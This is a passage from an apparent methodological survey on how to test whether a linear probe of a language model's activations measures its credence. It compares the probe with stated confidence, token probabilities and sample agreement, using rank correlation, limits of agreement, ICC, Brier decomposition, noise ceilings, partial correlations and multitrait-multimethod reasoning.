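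Kim and Kang's results show that the token probability depends on much besides the model's credence, unless asking for a short guess changes what the model believes about the answer. An unchanged probe might therefore agree with the token probability under one prompt and disagree with it under another. Because Kim and Kang's labels record correctness, their results can't be used to tell which prompt brings the token probability closest to the credence. When they fitted a correction to the token probabilities under one prompt and applied it under the other, the Brier score was on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted under the prompt where it was applied. A researcher who rescales token probabilities before comparing them with a probe has to refit the correction for each prompt.

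## How to measure agreement between a probe and a confidence signal

Once a researcher has found a confidence signal about the same propositions as the probe and chosen a prompt for reading it, each statement has two numbers, one from the probe and one from the confidence signal. How well they agree depends on the statistic, because two measures can rank statements in the same order while differing widely in level, or stay close in level while ranking the statements in opposite orders.

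### Four statistics that can contradict each other

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The mean absolute gap is the average size of the difference between the two scores. Thresholded agreement is the share of statements for which both scores fall on the same side of a cutoff, usually 0.5. A researcher can also compare calibration curves, which plot the fraction of true statements in each bin of scores against the average score in that bin.

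The first three give conflicting verdicts on two invented sets of four statements:

| | Probe | Signal | Rank correlation | Mean absolute gap | Same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, different level | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Similar level, opposite order | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 | −1 | 0.04 | 100% |

The first row is what we would see if the model reported its credence on an inflated scale. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence can differ greatly in level. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token-probability confidence on the same questions. The two signals can also rank items differently. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no rank correlation between them when two models rated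 their own translations.

Thresholding both measures at 0.5 and counting how often they match discards the most information. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement. A high agreement rate can also arise by chance. If each measure exceeds 0.5 on 90% of statements and the two are independent, they will still agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation between the two scores than base models (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance), but they also had a larger distance between the scores (0.271 against 0.241) and worse-calibrated stated confidence. Both the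 correlation and the distance tended to be higher when stated confidence varied more. This makes sense, since a nearly constant score can't rank anything, and a score that varies a lot can end up further from the other one.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two instruments for measuring something like blood pressure. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* recounts that Altman and Bland objected to using correlation because two methods can be associated without being interchangeable. Their alternative, the limits of agreement, is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of differences lie within these limits if the differences are roughly normal and their mean and spread are constant along the scale, as *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains. The first row of the table doesn't meet these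 conditions, since the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.05 as the scores rise. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores would reveal the pattern. The limits don't determine how large a gap is acceptable, so the researcher has to decide that in advance.

The intraclass correlation comes in two versions that help to separate order from level. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both to compare language-model judges with human ones. For $n$ statements and $k$ measures,

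$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}, \qquad \text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

Here $MS_R$ is the mean square between statements, $MS_C$ the mean square between measures, and $MS_E$ the residual mean square. A constant shift between the measures lowers the absolute-agreement version, ICC(A,1), but not the consistency version, ICC(C,1). If a probe returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the signal is 0.2 higher each time, ICC(C,1) is 1 and ICC(A,1) is 0.77.

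### Equal calibration without agreement on individual statements

Similar calibration curves are the weakest evidence of agreement. Suppose half of 1,000 statements are true. A probe gives 0.9 to 500 statements, of which 450 are true, and 0.1 to the other 500, of which 50 are true. The confidence signal is 0.5, the base rate, for every statement. Both have an expected calibration error of 0, yet they differ by 0.4 on every statement.

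A decomposition of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, shows what calibration leaves out. Sort the scores into bins, and let bin $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ statements, with average score $s_k$ and fraction true $o_k$. If $\bar{o}$ is the fraction true overall, and all the scores within a bin are equal, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

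Resolution is high when the score sorts statements into groups with very different rates of truth. Uncertainty depends only on the test set. Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", but psychologists use that word for the consistency of a measure. In the example, the calibration term is 0 for both the probe and the constant signal, and uncertainty is 0.25. The constant signal has a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, while the probe has a resolution of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.09.

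Even equal resolution doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose half the statements are about geography and half about chemistry, and half the statements in each subject are true. The probe gives well-calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in geography and 0.5 throughout chemistry, and the signal does the same with the subjects swapped. They have identical calibration curves, resolutions (0.08) and Brier scores (0.17), but they differ by 0.4 on every statement and their correlation is 0. The probe suggests that the model knows geography but no chemistry, while the signal suggests the opposite.

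Truth labels can improve the forecasts in such a case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that when two models of the probability of an outcome disagree substantially, a researcher can use the disagreement to falsify and improve at least one of them. Here, taking the geography scores from the probe and the chemistry scores from the signal would lower the Brier score to 0.09, but the combined scores wouldn't necessarily measure the language model's credences better.

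### How noise limits a correlation

A low correlation may also just mean that one of the measures is noisy. Psychologists define the reliability of a measure as the share of the variance in its scores that is not error. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, describe it as the extent to which a measure consistently ranks individuals, which for a credence probe are statements.

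Write the probe's score as $X = T + e$ and the signal as $Y = U + f$, where $T$ and $U$ are the values that noise-free versions would give. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to $T$ and $U$, they leave the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ unchanged on average but inflate both variances. So

$$\text{Corr}(X, Y) = \text{Corr}(T, U)\sqrt{r_X r_Y} \le \sqrt{r_X r_Y}$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities. Suppose stated confidence has a reliability of 0.25 and the probe has a reliability of 0.90. The highest correlation one can expect to observe is √(0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.47, even if the two would agree perfectly without noise. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to 0.40/0.47 ≈ 0.84 between the noise-free values. Blaming the probe for the modest 0.40 would be a mistake. Making the probe perfectly reliable would raise the ceiling only to 0.50, while making stated confidence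 perfectly reliable would raise it to 0.95.

Correlations in the literature are often low. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.23 between the length-normalized log-probability of an answer and the confidence stated in the same run. Without knowing how reliable each signal is, it is hard to tell whether the signals are weakly related or just noisy.

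The formula assumes that the two measures' errors are uncorrelated. A shared error adds to the covariance, and the observed correlation can even exceed the ceiling. The formula is for Pearson correlation, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations. The reliabilities also have to come from a set of statements similar to the one used for the correlation because, as Hedge and colleagues stress, reliability falls when the true values vary less and the noise stays the same. For example, if the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the noise-free scores have a variance of 0.09, reliability is 0.90. On a set of easy statements where the noise-free scores have a variance of only 0.01, it drops to 0.50.

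Stated confidence often has little variation for a probe to agree with. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts and reported their confidence. About 30% of the confidence reports were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time.

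Correcting a correlation for noise can also produce values far from the true one. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected ones ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. This happens partly because the reliabilities used in the correction are themselves estimates. In *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, Moss (2026) derives a confidence interval that accounts for this. With an observed correlation of 0.6, two five-item scales with reliabilities of 0.5, and samples of 100, the standard interval runs from 0.95 to 1, while Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1. Moss advises researchers to check whether scores cluster at either end of the scale, as stated confidence tends to do.

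Estimating the reliabilities takes some care. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability (repeating the same prompt), parallel-forms reliability (using equivalent prompts) and internal consistency (asking several questions about the same thing). At temperature 0, test-retest reliability is close to perfect because the model always picks the most probable token. A frozen probe also returns the same number whenever it reads the same activations. Neither fact shows how much the score depends on incidental wording. To measure that, a researcher should reword the statements and correlate the scores across wordings, and could also retrain the probe on different samples of data.

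Mahaut and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how consistent probe scores are. Besides rewording facts, they translated them from English into French and Polish. For the larger models, confidence scores for the same facts had rank correlations above 0.7 between every pair of languages, and of 0.87 to 0.92 for the largest Falcon models. The score distributions still differed significantly between languages, so a fact could rank similarly in two languages but get different scores. These correlations may also overstate the consistency of a probe trained to separate true from false statements, since a test set containing both guarantees a lot of variation in its scores. Its scores for true statements alone could be less consistent.

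High reliability doesn't prove that a measure is good, either. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer placed in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time.

### A pre-registered comparison of three signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, encountered most of these problems in a single study. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four instruction-tuned and one base, on six tiers of questions: trivia about popular subjects, trivia about obscure subjects, deliberately hard factual questions, grade-school word problems, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. There were 30 combinations of model and tier, or cells, with 500 questions each. They committed in advance to five hypotheses and the rules for passing them.

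They compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a linear probe that read the last token of the prompt. The probe was trained to predict whether the ten answers had above-median semantic entropy for that cell. It therefore predicted how consistent the model's answers would be, rather than whether they would be right or how much credence the model gave a particular statement.

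The first hypothesis was that stated confidence would be stable across three formats, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair. The formats were a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and verbal label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
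| Verbal label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and passing scored 0. A model with credence $c$ in its answer can expect $c - 2(1-c) = 3c - 2$ points for answering, so it should answer only if $c$ is above two-thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those. The clustering near 100 probably explains some of the low correlations, since it leaves little variation in the number format.

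If the reliability is 0.247 for stated confidence and an assumed 0.90 for the probe, the ceiling on their correlation is again about 0.47. This figure is rough because the formats aren't truly parallel and one of them has only two outcomes, which itself limits the correlation. Across all cells, the raw correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.086. Dividing by the ceiling gives about 0.18, so on these assumptions noise doesn't fully explain the low correlation. The signals are also about different things, since stated confidence concerns correctness and the probe concerns consistency.

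Ghosh and colleagues then recalibrated each signal within each cell, and the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty between cells. For example, suppose the model is right 80% of the time in an easy cell and 20% of the time in a hard cell of the same size. Recalibration pulls both signals toward 0.8 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second, even if neither predicts which questions in a cell the model gets right. If each signal still varies around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other, the variance is 0.09 between cells and 0.01 within them. The pooled correlation is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, although the correlation within each cell is 0. Recalibration that preserves order cannot improve the ranking within a cell, so any improvement in the pooled ranking has to come from moving the cells relative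 to each other.

Statisticians know this hazard well from other fields. In a simulation of gene-expression data, *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* combined groups that had no correlation within them and got pooled correlations from −0.56 to 0.48, only because the groups had different averages. An association can also reverse within subgroups, and Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that this is more common than people think.

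In another example, Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal over all the questions in a setting (a task, model and prompt) and found a correlation of 0.483 between the averages. The correlation was 0.261 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Much of the overall correlation arose because instruction-tuned models generally had higher values on both signals. The correlation across individual questions was only 0.135 on average.

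Ghosh and colleagues compared how well the three signals predicted whether an answer was correct. They used the 842 test questions, from 10 cells, for which they had all three signals. The models got 28% of these questions right. The scores seem to be the recalibrated ones.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
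| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first and agreement among samples last on expected calibration error, while the Brier score reverses the order. Stated confidence did well on calibration because it stayed near the base rate, like the constant signal in the earlier example. In 9 of the 10 cells it never exceeded 0.5. The probe had almost the same calibration error but about 1.6 times the resolution, so comparing calibration alone would again miss a real difference. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement among samples would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. In the original, pre-registered run, the calibration errors were too close to rank the signals.

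They also compared the probes with a simple baseline, a classifier that used only the words in the prompt and gave more weight to rare ones. At the earliest layer where the probe became informative, the baseline beat it in 12 of the 24 cells that passed their validity checks in a follow-up run, including 9 of the 11 factual ones. All 24 probes beat the baseline at their best layers, but a cell could pass the checks only if its probe did so at some layer. The early-layer result weakens the study's finding that probes become informative earlier for factual questions (about 7% of the way through the layers, on average) than for mathematics (about 28%). It also suggests a possible shared error, since a probe and a confidence signal may both respond to words that mark a question as obscure. A researcher should therefore measure how well the baseline agrees with the signal and how much the probe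 adds.

A further hypothesis was that disagreements between signals would fall into distinct types, depending on features of the question. Using a cutoff of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues found that 90 of 831 questions had low stated confidence but high agreement among samples, while only 9 had the opposite pattern. This imbalance is weak evidence of a tendency to understate confidence, because in 8 of the 9 cells recalibrated stated confidence never crossed 0.5, which made the opposite pattern impossible there. All 90 cases came from two cells, and all 9 came from another.

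Without the cutoff, the difference between the two signals had a mean of −0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.114, so the models as a group had almost no bias toward understating or overstating their confidence after recalibration. The limits of agreement are about −0.23 and 0.22, still a wide range for individual questions.

The study could not test its remaining hypothesis, a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, because the base model used essentially only two of the five verbal labels. The study also covers only one family of small models, so its correlations may not hold for larger models or other families.

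### What a comparison should report

The basic result should be item-level agreement within each task and model. A rank correlation measures how similarly the probe and the confidence signal rank the items, and a mean absolute gap or limits of agreement measure how far apart their values are. For a single summary figure, a researcher can use the repeated measures correlation. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe it as a way to estimate the association that groups have in common without mixing in the differences between them. They wrote about repeated measurements of people, but a researcher can treat each task as a group in the same way.

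The report should give, next to each correlation, the reliability of both signals, estimated from rewordings of the same statements, and the maximum correlation those reliabilities allow. If stated confidence barely correlates with itself across formats, a low correlation with the probe is weak evidence against the probe.

The report should also give results before and after recalibration. Raw scores show whether the two measures agree in level, and recalibrated scores show whether a change of scale removes any gap. The researcher should fit the recalibration on separate questions. Fitting both measures to truth labels brings back the problem with misconceptions, and the shared labels alone can make the two agree. A safer option is to fit an increasing curve from the signal to the probe's scores, which needs no labels.

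Suppose the rank correlation within tasks is 0.40, with a ceiling of about 0.47, and a recalibration curve shrinks the mean absolute gap from 0.30 to 0.05. The two measures then order the statements about as similarly as their noise allows, and most of their difference in level comes from scale. If the gap shrinks but the correlation within tasks is near 0, the curve has probably just flattened the signal toward the probe's average, so the recalibrated gap should be compared with the gap that a constant score would leave.

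## When agreement supports both measures

Even if the probe and the confidence signal correlate as strongly as measurement noise allows, the correlation doesn't show why they agree. Both may track the model's credence, or both may respond to something else, such as how famous the subject of a statement is. Agreement is strong evidence for both measures only if they would be unlikely to agree without tracking credence.

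### What the covariance contains

Treat each score again as credence plus error, $P = C + e_P$ for the probe and $S = C + e_S$ for the surrogate, but now let all three parts vary from statement to statement. The covariance of the two scores, which is large when they rise and fall together, is

$$\text{Cov}(P,S) = \text{Var}(C) + \text{Cov}(C, e_S) + \text{Cov}(C, e_P) + \text{Cov}(e_P, e_S)$$

If neither error is related to the credence, the two middle terms are zero:

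$$\text{Cov}(P,S) = \text{Var}(C) + \text{Cov}(e_P, e_S)$$

Comparing the probe with the surrogate gives only the left side. In the three invented cases below, each score has a variance of 0.05 and their covariance is 0.04, so their correlation is always 0.80.

| Variance of the credence | Covariance of the errors | Correlation of probe and surrogate | Correlation of probe and credence |
|---|---|---|---|
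| 0.04 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 | none |

The last row describes either a test set on which the model's credence never varies or a model that has no credences at all. The correlation of 0.80 supports both measures only if the researcher has reason to think the covariance of the errors is small.

### How much one agreement is worth

We can also make this point with a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds.

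Suppose a probe scores a model's answers to a set of questions, and we count it as agreeing with P(True) when both scores are on the same side of 0.5. The probe may measure the model's credence, or it may be a difficulty detector, which gives high scores to answers to easy questions regardless of what this particular model knows. The second possibility is realistic, since Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their models predicted which questions another would answer correctly as well as that model did.

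On ordinary easy questions, the model is usually confident and the difficulty detector usually gives a high score, so the two hypotheses predict nearly the same thing. The researcher could instead choose easy questions that this model happens not to know and obscure ones that it does. The agreement rates here are invented:

| | Easy questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate if the probe reads credence | 95% | 85% |
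| Agreement rate if it detects difficulty | 90% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio for one agreement | 1.06 | 2.83 |
| Likelihood ratio for one disagreement | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If the probe agrees with P(True) on 19 of 20 easy questions, the combined ratio is about 1.06¹⁹ × 0.50 ≈ 1.4 (using the unrounded ratio). Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely should then assign 58% probability to the credence reader. Agreement on 4 of 5 chosen questions is much better evidence, despite the lower agreement rate and smaller number of questions. The ratio is 2.83⁴ × 0.21 ≈ 14, which would move the same person from 50% to 93%.

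These calculations treat the questions as independent, which overstates the evidence if a probe that fails on one question tends to fail on similar ones. Choosing questions with large gaps between P(True) and difficulty can also bias the test, because some of the gaps will be errors in P(True). It is better to choose the questions with one wording of the prompt and test with another. The ratio of 14 counts only against the difficulty detector, not against other possibilities, such as a probe that detects how plausible an answer sounds.

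### Where shared error comes from

The most direct way to create a shared error is to train the probe on the surrogate's own values. If the training succeeds, the probe returns the best prediction of $S$ from the activations $h$. Assuming that the activations determine the credence, this prediction is

$$P = E[S \mid h] = C + E[e_S \mid h]$$

The probe's error is then the part of the surrogate's error that the activations predict, and the covariance of the two errors is the variance of that part. Testing on new questions doesn't remove this covariance. For example, a surrogate that overrates statements about celebrities will also overrate new ones, and the probe will have learned to do the same.

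For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the variation among sampled answers. The probes agreed moderately with how consistent the samples were in most combinations of model and task, but hardly at all with stated confidence, which was not used to train them.

A researcher can avoid this circularity by testing the probe on a signal or behaviour it was not fitted to. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long working before they answer. Whenever a model reached a candidate answer, they asked for its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations raised stated confidence, as expected, but it also made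 the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" and reconsider. The ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped at that answer (a rank correlation of 0.22 within a response, where the maximum possible was 0.57), so the direction probably did not pick up reconsidering from its training labels alone. It could still be a direction for sounding sure, which would affect both the stated rating and how often the model writes "Wait".

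A probe on the last layer can agree with the surrogate by construction. A language model scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum of its final activations, with weights $u_T$ for "True" and $u_F$ for "False", and then converts the scores to probabilities. If $h$ is the list of final activations, after any last rescaling, the renormalized probability of "True" is

$$\frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F} = \sigma\big((u_T - u_F)\cdot h\big)$$

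This is a linear probe with $w = u_T - u_F$ and $b = 0$. A probe trained at the point where the model is about to write "True" or "False" can recover these weights, in which case the researcher has computed the same number twice.

Researchers can avoid this by reading a middle layer at the end of the statement, before the prompt asks about truth. The probe need not lose much accuracy. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, got AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single middle layer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A researcher who needs a late layer can remove the component of the activations along $u_T - u_F$, retrain the probe, and see how much agreement is left.

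Familiarity and plausibility are harder to deal with, because they can affect two measures that share no training data or computation. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish information about the question from information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict its mistakes from the subject alone. In one of their datasets, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas. The question's format can also help predict mistakes, since a model that guesses on a two-option question is right half the time. Seo and colleagues estimate how well question information alone would predict mistakes and subtract this from the probe's performance.

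Ghosh and colleagues used a word-based baseline to predict whether sampled answers would vary. On factual questions, its average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the probes at their best layers. On grade-school word problems, the averages were about 0.55 and 0.71. Probes and surrogates could therefore agree on factual questions largely because of the words in them, while the wording of the word problems is much less predictive.

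A partial correlation applies the same idea to agreement. If $F$ is the baseline's score, the correlation that remains between probe and surrogate once we take out what each shares with $F$ is

$$r_{PS \cdot F} = \frac{r_{PS} - r_{PF}\, r_{SF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PF}^2)(1 - r_{SF}^2)}}$$

If the probe and surrogate correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with the baseline, their partial correlation, controlling for the baseline, is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51 ≈ 0.22. This correction can remove real variation in credence along with the shared error, because a model may really be less sure about obscure subjects. Subtracting performance scores has the same drawback. Holding the question fixed and varying the answer, as with the two painters of *The Grey Harbour*, is a cleaner control. The subject is then equally familiar in both statements, although one name may still sound more plausible.

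Truth labels are the remaining source. They can enter the probe through its training, and the surrogate through recalibration or the training of a P(IK) head. They can also enter unnoticed. Ghosh and colleagues originally converted each confidence phrase, such as "fairly confident", to the fraction of answers with that phrase that were correct. They recognised that this was circular and switched to a fixed conversion that uses no answer key. Keeping truth labels out of one of the two measures removes the common training target. But a probe trained on truth will still agree with a label-free surrogate wherever the model's beliefs are true, so the test also needs questions on which the model's beliefs are false.

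### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity requires that the test not correlate too highly with measures of traits it is supposed to differ from. They treat independence as a matter of degree, so agreement shows reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. Agreement between two prompts for stated confidence therefore mostly shows reliability. A probe and P(True) differ more, but both draw on the same network, possibly on the same forward pass.

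One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of each rating (0.82 and 0.80), so the ratings hardly distinguished the two traits. The two measures of courtesy, the rating and the word-association score, correlated at only 0.13.

The same analysis for a credence probe needs at least one other trait, measured both from activations and from output. Familiarity is an obvious choice. The researcher could train a second probe to predict how often a statement's subject appears in text, and ask the model to rate how well known the subject is. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

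| | Credence probe | Familiarity probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe | 0.60 | | |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Stated familiarity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The credence probe correlates at 0.55 with P(True), but almost as strongly with stated familiarity (0.50), which differs from it in both trait and method, and more strongly with the familiarity probe (0.60). These correlations show little that is specific to credence. If the two correlations of 0.50 were 0.10 instead, the same 0.55 would be much better evidence. They needn't be zero, because a model's credences may really depend on familiarity.

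Campbell and Fiske concluded from the studies they reviewed that the measurement method often influences scores more than the trait does. Something similar may happen with a model's outputs. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports that three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check based on whether they chose to keep or withdraw an answer and whether they bet on it. When the same models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on a different set of questions, the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Because the questions changed along with the format, the format may not fully explain the difference, but a researcher can't assume that a surrogate validated in one format is valid in another.

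### Estimating the probe's reliability from three measures

Two measures give one correlation, which can't show how good either measure is. With a third, the probe's reliability can be estimated under a strong assumption. Let $V$ be stated confidence, and let $\rho_P$, $\rho_S$ and $\rho_V$ be the correlations of the three measures with the credence. If each measure is linearly related to the credence and the errors are all unrelated, then

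$$r_{PS} = \rho_P \rho_S, \qquad r_{PV} = \rho_P \rho_V, \qquad r_{SV} = \rho_S \rho_V$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the probe:

$$\frac{r_{PS}\, r_{PV}}{r_{SV}} = \rho_P^2$$

This is the share of the variance in the probe's scores that comes from credence. It is stricter than a reliability estimated from rewordings, because responding consistently to something irrelevant does not raise it.

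Suppose $r_{PS}$ is 0.56, $r_{PV}$ is 0.48 and $r_{SV}$ is 0.42. The probe's estimated reliability is 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, and its estimated correlation with the credence is the square root of that, 0.80. The same method, which doesn't require observing the credence, gives correlations of 0.70 for P(True) and 0.60 for stated confidence.

Nutritionists use the formula to check diet questionnaires, since nobody can observe what people usually eat either. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* measures folate intake with a questionnaire, repeated interviews about the previous day's food, and a blood test. The questionnaire correlates at 0.49 with the interviews and 0.45 with the blood test, which correlate at 0.48 with each other. The estimated correlation between the questionnaire and true intake is therefore √(0.49 × 0.45/0.48) ≈ 0.68.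 But people who misremember their diet on a questionnaire may misremember it in an interview too. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, some researchers therefore treat the estimate as an upper limit and the questionnaire's correlation with the blood test as a lower limit.

Shared error can distort the estimate for a credence probe in the same way. Suppose the true correlations with credence are 0.50 for the probe, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.60 for stated confidence, so the probe's true reliability is 0.25. Without shared error, $r_{PS}$ would be 0.35. If the errors of the probe and P(True) correlate at 0.34, perhaps because both respond to familiarity, this adds 0.21 to $r_{PS}$. The researcher then observes $r_{PS} = 0.56$, $r_{PV} = 0.30$ and $r_{SV} = 0.42$, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 × 0.30/0.42 = 0.40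 instead of 0.25.

The data can't expose the mistake. The statistical model has three unknowns and three correlations to fit, so it reproduces the correlations exactly even though its estimates are wrong. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, such as a reliability above 1, which shows that an assumption has failed or that the sample was unlucky, but here all three estimates lie between 0 and 1. Error shared by P(True) and stated confidence, which both depend on how the language model answers prompts, would instead raise $r_{SV}$ and make the probe look worse than it is.

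Kenny (2011), in *Single Latent Variable Model*, gives three measures with unrelated errors as the minimum for estimating a model of this kind. Testing it takes a fourth. Four measures have six correlations but only four unknowns, and the model requires the correlations to satisfy

$$r_{PS}\, r_{VW} = r_{PV}\, r_{SW} = r_{PW}\, r_{SV}$$

where $W$ is the new measure. Let $W$ be the model's willingness to bet on each statement, with a correlation of 0.80 with the credence and an error unrelated to the others. Its correlations with the probe, P(True) and stated confidence are then 0.40, 0.56 and 0.48. The three products are

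- $r_{PS}\, r_{VW}$ = 0.56 × 0.48 ≈ 0.27
- $r_{PV}\, r_{SW}$ = 0.30 × 0.56 ≈ 0.17
- $r_{PW}\, r_{SV}$ = 0.40 × 0.42 ≈ 0.17

The mismatch shows that the statistical model is wrong. It suggests that either the probe and P(True) share an error or stated confidence and betting do, but it doesn't show which. If the researcher has other reasons to suspect the first pair, leaving out P(True) gives 0.30 × 0.40/0.48 = 0.25, the correct reliability.

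Passing this test doesn't rule out an error shared by all four measures. If familiarity raises every score, the products can match perfectly even though the "credence" behind them is partly familiarity. Adding more measures also makes related errors more likely. *Reforming Triple Collocation*, which extends a similar method for comparing three measures, says the assumption of unrelated errors will almost certainly fail with more than three. The calculation therefore can't replace test questions on which credence and alternatives such as familiarity predict different scores.

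### Questions on which the model is confidently wrong

When the model holds a misconception, its credence differs from the truth, as in the Great Wall example. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers, targets such misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared P(True) with an activation-based score on TruthfulQA and on three ordinary datasets covering science, fact-checking and common sense.

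To build their score, they used truth labels to reduce the activations to between 2 and 12 dimensions and found the average position $\mu_c$ of correct answers and $\mu_i$ of incorrect ones. The score for an answer at position $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert} + e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert}}$$

so it is above 0.5 when the answer is closer to the correct average. Trained linear probes performed about equally well. These are the AUROCs for one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with the activation-based score fitted separately to each set:

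| Question set | P(True) | Activation-based score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Both scores do well on the ordinary sets, but this is weak evidence that both track credence. Any two scores that separate true answers from false ones will correlate. If half the answers are correct and the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, two scores with AUROCs of 0.95 have a correlation of about 0.58 even if they are uncorrelated within each group. The model's beliefs on these sets are probably mostly true, so a truth detector and a credence reader would give similar results.

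On TruthfulQA, the two scores differ widely, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives P(True) an AUROC of 0.64 for the same model and questions. Cho and colleagues conclude that the output reflects what the model believes, while the activations reflect what is correct. On this reading, their score is an actual example of the error-detecting probe, and its AUROC of 0.93 counts against it as a measure of credence. But a model's activations can contain information about correctness only through something the model has learned. For example, it may have learned which claims appear in careful sources and which in casual conversation, and that distinction need not be a degree of belief.

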